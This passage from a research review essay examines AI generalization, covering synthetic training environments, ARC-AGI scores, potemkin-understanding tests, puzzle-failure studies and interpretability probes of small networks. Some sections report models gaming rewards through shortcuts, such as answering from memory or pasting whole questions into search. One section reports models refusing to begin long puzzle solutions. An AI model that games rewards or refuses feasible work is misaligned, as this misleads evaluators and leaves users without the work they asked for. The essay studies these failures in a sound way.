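| 3B, fictional world | 52.8 | 35.9 | 34.8 | 27.6 |
| 3B, Wikipedia | 56.6 | 37.6 | 25.1 | 21.3 |
| 7B, fictional world | 58.1 | 40.3 | 41.8 | 34.9 |
| 7B, Wikipedia | 65.6 | 43.2 | 33.8 | 30.7 |

The models trained on Wikipedia lost 9 to 13 points when invented names replaced real ones, while those trained on fiction did about equally well on both versions. Kabra and colleagues conclude that questions about the real world let a model use facts it had memorized. If it knows who directed a film, for example, it can skip that search and still earn the reward. In the fictional world this never works, so the model has to search.

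Training on fiction has only a limited advantage over training on Wikipedia. On SynthWorlds-RM, where the people and things are real, both Qwen models did slightly better after training on Wikipedia. For Llama and Phi, Wikipedia training remained better on the newer benchmarks too. Training on fiction also did not reduce Phi's dependence on real names. Its score was 7.0 points higher with real names than with invented ones before training, and 8.4 points higher afterwards.

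### When more variety created a shortcut

Kabra and colleagues then made the training questions more varied. In one version, half the questions asked for a comparison, such as which of two people is older. Models trained on this version did better on comparison questions in real benchmarks, but no better overall than models trained on plain chains of hops.

Another version added descriptions, as in "Who is the friend, whose hobby is reading, of the parent of Alice?" Although these questions look harder, some details, such as an exact date of birth, are so distinctive that a model could paste the whole question into the search tool and get the right article at once, without breaking the question into steps. Models trained this way also pasted in whole questions on real benchmarks, where this seldom works, and they did worse than models trained on plain chains.

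One benchmark question asks what song Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of "Valotte". The model trained with descriptions searched for the whole question, tried several near-copies of it, and answered "Too Late for Goodbyes", one of the performer's own songs. The model trained on plain chains first identified the performer as Julian Lennon, then searched for the song McCartney had written for him and found "Hey Jude".

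This result counts against the simplest version of the optimists' view. In the formula $Ks^n$, each new environment is another chance for shortcuts to fail, but a new kind of question can also introduce a shortcut. Similarly, the researchers had already removed "how many" questions because a model can earn rewards on them too easily.

The study also provides little evidence about deployment. Each benchmark has its own limited collection of passages, including those that contain the answer. When the researchers pooled all the collections, the trained Qwen 7B model lost only 1.9 points on average, but the trained Llama lost 5.2. They did not test the models on the open web, where pages contradict each other and users ask vague questions.

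### Synthetic shops, inboxes and tools

Agents that act on databases or websites need environments that change in response to their actions. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model write 1,000 such environments, including shops, travel services and financial tools. Each has a working database, about 35 tools and code to check whether the agent has completed its task. Each environment cost about 57 cents to make. When two language models inspected a sample of 100, one reported bugs in 74 and the other in 83.

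The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 model on 526 of these environments. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 53.8 to 65.9 on a test of tool calling, from 26.4 to 33.5 on τ²-bench, where it serves simulated customers, and from 6.7 to 11.2 on a set of real online tools. Training the 4-billion-parameter model in only 10 environments severely damaged its performance, but training it in 100 improved performance substantially, and training it in 526 improved it further.

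The gains were uneven, though they fit the pattern optimists expect. On the tool-calling test, the 8-billion-parameter model improved by 26.7 points on tasks that needed few calls but by only 1.1 on those that needed the most. Its score for recognizing when no tool was suitable fell from 76.4 to 70.8. Wang and colleagues suspect that their reward caused this decline, because it always favored calling a tool. All 526 environments shared that reward, so adding more of the same kind would not have helped.

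Another shared feature of training was that the agent always received a shortened conversation history. When the researchers gave the 4-billion-parameter model the full history instead, its score on τ²-bench dropped from 22.6 to 9.4, below the original model's 15.8. On the tool-calling test it lost less than 3 points. This is a strong example for skeptics, because the model had trained on hundreds of different services and still did badly on one benchmark when it received more information than usual.

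In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the tools even more by giving each of 15,096 tasks its own small set, so an agent couldn't succeed by memorizing how one service works. They also removed details from the requests, so the agent had to ask a simulated user for them. A language model played both the user and the tools, and kept a list of its earlier replies so that the same call would get a consistent answer. After training, their models with 8 to 14 billion parameters outperformed a 32-billion-parameter model on several benchmarks.

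Microsoft's Fara-1.5, a family of models that operate a web browser, learned from both real and synthetic sites. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) collected demonstrations on a wide range of live websites and built six working replicas, including an email service and a calendar, for actions that would be risky on a real account. An agent built on GPT-5.4 performed the tasks, and Fara learned to imitate its successful attempts. The 9-billion-parameter version completed 63.4% of tasks on Online-Mind2Web, a test with 300 tasks on 136 popular sites, compared with about 34% for the previous Fara model.

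Awadallah and colleagues hold that the diversity of environments matters more than the amount of data. Their main result can't establish this, because they also changed the underlying model, the demonstrator and the checks on its work. They built six replicas, favoring depth over number. A model can learn things from one replica with a realistic inbox that a hundred simple ones leave out, so the number of environments is a poor measure of their variety. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, that researchers have good ways to check whether an environment works correctly, but have done too little to evaluate how diverse environments are or how closely they match the real world.

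### New puzzle formats

The ARC-AGI tests show what happens when the format itself changes. In the first version, from 2019, the player must work out a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 kept this format with harder rules. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organizers intend every version to be easy for people and hard for AI, and ARC-AGI-3 is the first major change of format. It replaces the grid puzzles with the small games described earlier in connection with GPT-6 Astra.

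*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) still described language models as scoring below 20% on ARC-AGI-2. They scored above 90% on many tests of knowledge, and the paper took this gap as a sign that knowledge and reasoning are separate. Newer models have since reached around 80% on ARC-AGI-2, often for a dollar or more per puzzle. On the original ARC-AGI, ARC Prize has verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

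When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, ARC Prize scored the preview version of the same Gemini model at 0.37%. The later scores also all come from ARC Prize, and the last one uses its Standard harness.

| Date in 2026 | Best model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| April (revised launch paper) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
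| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The scoring rule exaggerates the early gap. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, a system that completes a level in $a$ actions, where a strong human player needed $h$, earns

$$\Big(\frac{h}{a}\Big)^2$$

A system that finished every level but took ten times as many actions as the human would score 1%. For a system equally inefficient on every level, a score of 0.50% would mean about 14 times the human number of actions, 30.16% about 1.8 times, and 62.7% about 1.3 times. A system that left most levels unfinished could get the same low score, so we can't tell from the total alone how much a system had worked out.

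This history supports both sides in part. A model that had nearly mastered the first format scored close to zero on the third, as skeptics would predict. But while models took years to nearly master the first format, the best score on the third rose from under 1% to over 60% in about six months. The early scores did not reflect a lasting limit of language models.

The models may have improved through better general reasoning or through practice on games resembling the public examples. Companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to distinguish the two. ARC Prize found one sign of familiarity with the older puzzles when Gemini 3 referred to colors in its reasoning, although it had received the grids as numbers with no mention of color.

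### Training for the test

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever asked why models did so well on evaluations and still made elementary mistakes in practice. One of his explanations was that the people who design training environments take inspiration from the evaluations because they want new models to look good at release. He compared the result to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. That student may win more contests than one who practised for 100 hours and did well, but Sutskever expected the second student to have the better career.

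Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI cofounder, made a similar point in his *2025 LLM Year in Review*. Most benchmarks have answers that a program can check, and tasks like that also make good training environments. A company can therefore build many tasks close to a benchmark without copying any of its questions. Contamination checks would find nothing, but the model's skills would still be concentrated around the tests.

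Wang and colleagues report a possible case involving EnvScaler, a rival method that built 191 environments from existing collections of tasks. EnvScaler raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on τ²-bench from 26.4 to 39.4, more than their own method did, but lowered its score on the tool-calling test from 53.8 to 36.8. They suggest that EnvScaler's source tasks may overlap with τ²-bench, but they did not test this explanation, which favors their own method. EnvScaler also improved the model's score on one part of the tool-calling test, recognizing requests that no tool can handle.

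A broader criticism uses psychology's distinction between crystallized intelligence, which is stored knowledge and practised skills, and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to work out something unfamiliar. On this view, language models have mostly crystallized intelligence. Training in more environments adds to their stored skills, so they can do more of what people ask for and look more general. But each new field still needs its own data, and fields where data are scarce or slow to collect fall behind.

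One reply is that stored skills can be general. Training can teach a model to break a question into parts, try something else after an error and ask for a missing detail, and these habits are useful in tasks that no one anticipated. The models trained in the fictional world seem to have learned the first habit. Defenders also point out that language models have become much better at chess, although the number of chess games in their training text probably hasn't changed much.

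Another reply is that the criticism is correct but may not matter much in practice. If developers can close each gap within months of finding it, customers may not care whether the model generalized or the developer built another thousand environments. This argument works for gaps that somebody finds and can easily simulate. It is weaker when the first sign of a gap is a serious mistake, or when the task depends on a company's private systems, which an outside developer can't copy.

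### Results that would favor each side

A good experiment would hold back an entire kind of environment, such as everything that involves a calendar, and train copies of one model on increasing numbers of the other environments. If the score on calendar tasks kept rising and approached that of a copy trained on calendars, the optimists would be right about that task. The skeptics would be right if the score leveled off early and jumped only when calendar tasks were added to the training set. Wang and colleagues' comparison of 10, 100 and 526 environments is a start, but it used one small model and did not systematically hold back one kind of task.

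The experiment should also change something that all the training environments share, as the longer history did by accident. Optimists would expect a model trained in more environments to lose less performance from such a change, even though none of those environments included it.

The next change of ARC format will be a cruder test. If models that have mastered ARC-AGI-3 again score near zero at first, under a scoring rule that penalizes slow solutions less heavily, the skeptics will have a strong case that the earlier gains were specific to its games. A high first score would favor the optimists, provided the developers had not seen the format in advance.

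## Whether failures on altered questions show a lack of understanding

A language model may answer a question correctly and then fail a slightly altered version that almost anyone would pass. The failure can have several causes, as it can in people, who may define a term correctly in an exam and misuse it in an essay, or lose their place in a long calculation. Critics often conclude that the model never understood the original question, but to show this they need a way to tell the causes apart.

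### Why exams work for people

An exam covers a tiny fraction of what someone could ask about a concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that exams still work because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5 will give the wrong definition and write faulty haikus, so one good question exposes the mistake.

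Their formal version treats an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that labels every relevant statement or example as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is $f^{\star}$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions $S$ such that

$$f\in\mathcal{F}_h\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^{\star}(x)\ \text{for all }x\in S\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^{\star}$$

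A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must therefore understand the concept. The proof doesn't cover a model whose interpretation lies outside $\mathcal{F}_h$. Such a model could answer every keystone question correctly and still get other questions about the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding.

The ABAB rhyme scheme shows what is at stake:

| Interpretation of "ABAB" | Defines it | Recognizes it | Writes it |
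|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right | Right | Right |
| Confuses it with AABB | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Knows the definition but can't write a rhyme | Right | Right | Wrong |

If people only ever fit the first two rows, asking them for the definition is enough to test their understanding. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o fits the last row. It explained the rhyme scheme correctly, failed to rhyme when asked to write in it, and then correctly answered that its words didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no person would give this combination of answers.

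*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorize definitions without being able to use them. If so, stating a definition correctly isn't enough to show understanding, even in people.

The formal definition also does not allow for slips. Any wrong answer makes $f$ differ from $f^{\star}$, so a poet who once miscounts the syllables in a haiku would count as not understanding haikus. GPT-4o spotted the false rhyme, which suggests that it had at least part of the concept and failed in choosing a word. A person who noticed the false rhyme would normally fix it before showing anyone the poem, but a model that answers without a draft cannot.

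### Defining a concept and using it

To measure how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to judge whether examples fit a concept, write new examples that met certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit.

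The researchers counted wrong answers only where the model had defined the concept correctly. They published rates of 0.55 for judging examples, 0.40 for writing them and 0.40 for editing them. Models actually misjudged about 28% of the examples, but the researchers doubled that rate because the questions were yes-or-no and they wanted guessing to score 1. The LessWrong post criticizes the doubling for inflating the numbers, but it wrongly halves the other two rates as well, which had not been doubled, and so reports 20% instead of the measured 40%.

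Averaging the seven models within each field, with the doubling removed, gives these error rates:

| Field | Judging examples | Writing examples | Editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary technique | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological bias | 35% | 16% | 29% |

A model that lacked a concept should have trouble both recognizing examples and writing them. But the models were best at judging examples in game theory, where they were worst at writing them, and the reverse was true for psychological biases. The tasks may explain much of this. One game theory task is to write a table of payoffs with nine outcomes, a specified number of which must be Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. All the payoffs must be different. Someone who understands Pareto optimality could easily fail to construct such a table without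 trial and error.

The examples of psychological bias came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a particular bias, and the majority judgment counted as the correct answer. If informed people often disagree about such posts, a model's 35% error rate is weak evidence of whether it understands the bias. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the questions to people who had passed the definition test, so nobody knows the human error rate. They do give examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make. Despite its objections, the LessWrong post guesses that people would do better and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalize badly.

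In a separate test that required no expert labels, the researchers asked nine models to write examples and non-examples of each concept, and later asked each model whether its own items fit. Models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases, with rates ranging from 1.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. A consistent but unusual interpretation of a concept can't explain these contradictions.

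In another automated test, models wrote and answered new questions related to exam questions they had got right, then graded their own answers. About 33% of o3-mini's grades did not match what it had been asked to write. Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound on potemkins, since a disagreement means that either the answer or the grade was mistaken. But careless mistakes can also cause disagreements, so the test gives a lower bound on errors, not on missing concepts. A model that contradicts itself in 1.5% of cases on one test and 33% on another clearly has trouble with more than consistency.

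### Irrelevant kiwis

GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in 2024, turned grade-school math problems into templates so that a program could change the names and numbers without changing how the problems are solved. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, a study of puzzle solving, cite it as evidence that small variations can disrupt a model's reasoning.

The Apple researchers also added irrelevant facts to the problems. In an example quoted in The Yale Review, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is still $44+58+88=190$, but a model that subtracts the five small kiwis gets 185. The models did much worse on problems like this than on the originals.

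Failing when the numbers change is weaker evidence that a model lacks a concept than failing when an irrelevant detail, such as the small kiwis, is added. Suppose a problem takes four calculations, and a model gets each one right 99% of the time with the original numbers and 97% of the time with harder ones. Its score falls from 96% to 89%, even though it uses the same correct method. A similar fall could also occur if the model had memorized some of the original answers.

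Subtracting the small kiwis from the total is a mistake in method. It suggests a shortcut, such as using every number in the problem, which works in most school exercises because they seldom include irrelevant numbers. Children who have done many such exercises might make the same mistake, so a fair comparison needs people with similar practice. Another useful test is to warn the model that some facts may be irrelevant. If the warning removes the mistake, the model can identify the relevant facts but had misidentified the kind of problem.

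The models tested were from 2024 or earlier. AI systems have since won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the old results are a poor guide to what current models can do. But olympiad problems rarely contain irrelevant details, and a model could become much better at hard mathematics while still tending to use every number in a problem, even the irrelevant ones.

### Puzzles with thousands of moves

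In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple made a broader claim about reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested them on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With equal computing budgets, ordinary models did better on the easiest puzzles and reasoning models on moderately hard ones. Both kinds failed on the hardest, however much computation they received. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models also used far fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) once a puzzle exceeded their abilities.

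The Tower of Hanoi takes at least $2^n-1$ moves with $n$ disks. Suppose a model knows the method perfectly but makes a random slip in one move out of a thousand:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

The model would seem to lose the ability to solve the puzzle between eight and twelve disks, even though its understanding had not changed. People would make mistakes too, and few would write out the 4,095 moves for twelve disks without taking a break.

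Some of the puzzles also had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. With a boat that holds three, at most five pairs can cross, but the Apple experiments also tested larger numbers. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* criticizes them for including these impossible cases, as Lawsen and colleagues had done in an earlier reply. Failing an impossible puzzle isn't evidence of poor reasoning, although a good solver might notice that it is impossible.

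Critics also suspected that models ran out of room to write their answers. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a new test using only the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution. Models could use up to 30,000 tokens and never reached that limit, so the paper concludes that token limits were not the main cause of failure.

The models may be giving up early. Dubach, in *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, reports that the software engineer Sean Goedecke found in his own tests that models often treat hundreds of steps as too many and refuse to start. That would also explain why they use fewer tokens on the hardest puzzles. Goedecke, in *The illusion of “The Illusion of Thinking”*, adds that the point of collapse may not be fixed, and that having such a point doesn't mean a model can't reason. He thinks these puzzles mostly test whether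 someone will carry out a long procedure.

Comparing puzzles can show whether length alone is responsible for a failure. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) gives the solution length for Checkers Jumping, another of the four puzzles, as $(N+1)^2-1$ moves. Seven checkers on each side therefore take 63 moves, the same as six disks. A model that reliably solves only one of these has some difficulty besides the number of moves. Another check is to ask for a short program that prints the moves, because the program is the same length for twelve disks as for three.

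### Correct answers from unintended rules

Tests that count only correct answers can also make a model look better than it is. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, therefore asked models to state the rule they had used. They gave OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles that are simpler than ARC's and grouped by concepts such as "inside and outside".

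One puzzle asks for the color in the middle of a row. In the text version, digits stand for colors, and Claude's rule was to take the second-smallest of the digits that appear least often. If the colors are 2, 5 and 8 in that order, the rule correctly gives 5. If the order changes to 5, 2, 8, the rule still gives 5, but the middle color is now 2.

When o3 was given the puzzles as text and could run Python code, it got 75.6% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, as did about 7% of people's. The researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the human rules. If only a correct grid with the intended rule counts, o3 solved 55% of the puzzles and people solved between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of the unclassified rules were right.

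The people saw colored pictures, not digits, so they could hardly have used the order of the digits as a clue. When o3 received pictures, it still gave unintended or wrong rules for about 30% of its correct grids. This suggests that digits weren't the only cause, though o3 could use code to turn the pictures back into numbers. Beger and colleagues accept that people given digits might take similar shortcuts. They disagree with researchers who treat high scores on the text version as proof of humanlike abstraction.

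When the puzzles were shown as pictures, grid scores also understated what the models had worked out. o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but got only 29.2% of the grids right, often because it misread the picture. The grid score alone would not have shown that o3 used shortcuts on text puzzles, or that it found the intended rule for some picture puzzles it got wrong.

A model may not have used the rule it stated, but the stated rules matched the models' grids in more than 90% of the cases that the researchers checked, including cases where the grid was incorrect. When each model tried 48 of the test grids three times, its stated rules fell into the same category all three times in only a little over half of the cases.

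### Similar tests on models from 2026

*PotARCin* applies the Potemkin method to newer models and the original ARC puzzles. Besides solving a puzzle, a model must write a program for its rule, judge five proposed examples, create a new example, repair a faulty one, and infer a possible starting grid from a result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 87.6% of the 400 puzzles but passed all five extra tests on only 37.6%. Kimi K2.5 solved 63.4% but did about as well as Claude on the extra tests.

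Much of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model with an independent 85% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed all five on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups, so about a fifth of its successes in each run did not repeat in the other.

The researchers checked this on 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had passed completely. A failure appeared in 25.5% of trials when the model took each of the five tests once, and in 20.2% when it took one test five times. Repeating one test would therefore have exposed most of the failures. When the researchers left out the task of creating examples, the two rates were nearly equal, at 15.0% and 14.4%.

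*PotARCin* also reports that when a model had written a correct program but failed another test, its answer agreed with its own program only 21.1% of the time. Most of this disagreement follows from how the researchers selected the cases, because a wrong answer has to disagree with a program that is right about that case. The figure is therefore weaker evidence of contradiction than it may seem, but it does show that those mistakes didn't come from consistently applying a wrong program.

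On 50 new puzzles, the five models passed all five extra tests only 1% to 8% of the time. The models mostly ran at low reasoning effort. The team confirmed only that at least one of two or three colleagues could solve each puzzle in the ordinary way. It did not give people the five extra tests, so this study has the same gap as the original Potemkin study.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,600 program-generated ConceptARC-style puzzles, each with ten test grids. The best open model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If a model had an independent 63.5% chance on each grid, it would get all ten right on only about 1% of the puzzles. So the successes are concentrated in certain puzzles, as one would expect if the models had found some rules and missed others.

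The same study gives a reason not to conclude from a low score on "counting" puzzles that a model lacks the concept of number. No model got more than about a third of those grids right, but in the 2025 ConceptARC study all three models had beaten people on counting, probably because many of the answers were small grids that were easy to write.

### What a mistake is evidence for

The keystone argument applies to failures as well as successes. One silly mistake can show that a person doesn't understand a concept, because people who do understand it seldom make that mistake. If models err in ways that people don't, we can't assume the same of models. Neither a correct definition of the ABAB rhyme scheme nor one false rhyme would then prove whether a model understands it.

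A missing concept should produce the same kind of mistake wherever the concept matters. Someone who judges rhymes by spelling will consistently pair "stone" with "gone", both when labeling poems and when writing them. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a possible case involving older ideas about motion. In two trials, Gemini 3.1 Pro did not come up with the idea that moving air or a stored "impetus" keeps an arrow flying, and it predicted that the arrow would drop straight down at once. The missing idea explains this wrong prediction. The study had only 15 trials, though, and repeating these two with the idea supplied would be a better test.

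Mistakes that a model makes on only some attempts at the same question suggest slips, as with many of GPT-5.4's failures. If mistakes appear only in long answers and disappear when the model is allowed to write a program, the likely cause is a limit on output length or on the model's ability to carry out many steps.

Researchers also need to know what a system could score without using the relevant information. On the new puzzles in *PotARCin*, a program that rejected every proposed example would have passed the judging test 16% of the time, while the model MiniMax M2.5 passed only 14% of the time. *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that neither a high nor a low score is good evidence if the test can't distinguish a system that ignores the relevant information from one that always gives the same answer.

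To support a claim about what a person would pass, researchers should give the same people both the original and the altered questions. If 100 people define the sunk cost fallacy correctly and 30 of them then disagree with the psychologists about the Reddit posts, a model that disagrees equally often shows no sign of a defect that people lack. Researchers should also compare the kinds of mistakes that people and models make, as *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) recommends for models of human thought, because two groups can have the same score for different reasons.

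For ConceptARC, equal conditions would mean giving some people grids of digits and asking them for their rules after wrong answers as well as right ones.

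## What the inside of trained networks shows

Researchers often can't tell from a network's answers alone whether it lacks a concept or has it but fails to apply it, so some examine the network itself. Each layer of a network turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Researchers can record and change all of these numbers, which lets them look for an internal world model, a representation that tracks the state of the things the input is about.

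### A board inside an Othello network

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of squares, such as "E3", without the board or the rules, and learned to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every game that opened with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, from the training data.

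The researchers trained probes to find out whether the network tracked the board. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some quantity from a network's activations, in this case whether a square is empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network, so training had made the board much easier to read from the activations.

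These probes were small neural networks. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums of the activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained these errors in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), not whether it is black or white. Let $s$ be $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours", and let $t$ be $+1$ on Black's turn and $-1$ on White's. The disc is black when the product $st$ is $+1$, and no weighted sum of $s$ and $t$ can sort all four combinations correctly. Linear probes trained to predict "mine" or "yours" instead were right more than 99% of the time. A probe may therefore fail only because it was trained to find the information in the wrong form, even though the network contains it.

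### Why a successful probe is weak evidence

The list of moves determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could compute the position itself even if the network had only stored the moves. Using a simple probe helps rule this out, as does comparing the result with one from an untrained network.

A network may also contain information that has no effect on its output. For example, a probe could perhaps read a patient's sex from a network that detects pneumonia, but that would not show that the diagnosis depends on the patient's sex.

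Researchers therefore intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as expected. Li and colleagues altered the Othello network's activations until the probe classified one disc as the other color, without changing the list of moves. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and extra moves. The predictions had 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked at least as well for boards that no legal game could produce, which can't have occurred in training. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer.

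These edits are strong evidence that the network uses its representation of the board, but it doesn't seem to rely on that alone. From about the middle of the game, it often identifies the legal moves before the layer where the whole board becomes readable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough at that stage, since few squares are empty and more of them are legal moves. Editing this representation still changes the predictions late in the game, so the network probably uses both methods.

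### How a network learned to add on a clock

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. If a clock has seven positions, numbered 0 to 6, then 5 + 4 = 2, because 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network to add on a clock with 113 positions and worked out its method.

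The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. With seven positions, each step is $w=360^\circ/7\approx51.4^\circ$, so 5 becomes about 257° and 4 becomes about 206°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them with a standard identity:

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

For 5 + 4, this gives $(-0.22)(-0.90)-(-0.97)(-0.43)\approx-0.22$. A similar identity gives a sine of about 0.97. Together they describe an angle of about 103°, or two steps around the clock. The network then gives each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is correct:

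| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

On a single clock with 113 positions, the correct answer would score 1 and the answers next to it 0.998, which is almost a tie. The network therefore uses five clocks whose hands turn at different speeds and adds their scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbors about −2.

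The researchers checked this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five speeds increased the error significantly, while keeping only the five reduced it by 70%.

The network trained on 30% of all possible pairs and memorized their answers during the first 1,400 or so passes through the data. The clock method formed gradually over the next 8,000 passes, but performance on new pairs hardly changed. It improved suddenly only after that, once a penalty on large weights had begun to remove the memorized answers. During those 8,000 passes, the network's skill would have looked hollow on any ordinary test, although a general method was already developing inside it.

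Researchers can easily miss a method like this. Earlier studies of networks that had learned to multiply on such a clock found no simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the pattern appears once researchers write the numbers as powers. On the seven-position clock, 5 is $3^5$ and 4 is $3^4$, so their product is $3^9$. Powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so $3^9$ is the same as $3^3$, or 6. The network had turned multiplication into addition of the exponents. Training also affects which method a network learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led to quite different methods for the same additions.

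### The taxi network's map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southwest". A network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time. Almost all its predicted turns were legal, and a probe could read the taxi's current position with 91% accuracy.

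When the researchers replaced 1% of the network's turns with other legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to between 66% and 69%, depending on how they chose the replacements. The training routes averaged about 38 turns, and roughly 68% of routes that long would have no replaced turns ($0.99^{38}\approx0.68$). So most routes with even one replaced turn apparently failed.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by the routes of another network, which had trained on random routes. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether occasional slips could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate and drew a map from those, which was much closer to the real Manhattan. They concluded that the network was far from recovering the street map.

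Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) disagreed in *World Modeling in Transformers* after examining the inside of the same random-route network. They could reliably read 99.6% of the intersections from its activations. A probe also identified where a legal move would lead in 89.2% of cases at intersections it had not been trained on. When they changed the network's internal representation of the taxi's position to a different intersection, it usually chose the correct turn for the new location.

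On this account, the network represents the street map well but sometimes loses track of the taxi's position. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their representations overlap. If the signal for the current position is weak, the representation of another intersection can become more active, and the network may choose a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's real position. Many of these errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar representations. The serious errors occur mainly when the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its destination, which almost never happened in training.

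If this explanation is right, strengthening the signal for the correct position should help. Doing so raised the share of routes with only legal moves from 91.5% to 97.3%, removing about two-thirds of the failures. In a harsh detour test, it raised success from 63.1% to 71.9%, removing only about a quarter of the failures. Either the repair was incomplete or something else also goes wrong on detours.

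The random errors that Vafa and colleagues added to correct routes were a poor model of these slips, because a network that confuses one intersection with another repeats the same kinds of mistakes, which can put false streets on a map. But their conclusion still holds for the network trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could read only 12.7% of its intersections reliably, even though the earlier probe was right 91% of the time on average.

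### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun, until it predicted their positions almost perfectly. Kepler could also predict orbits accurately, but Newton's law explains them and applies to many other problems:

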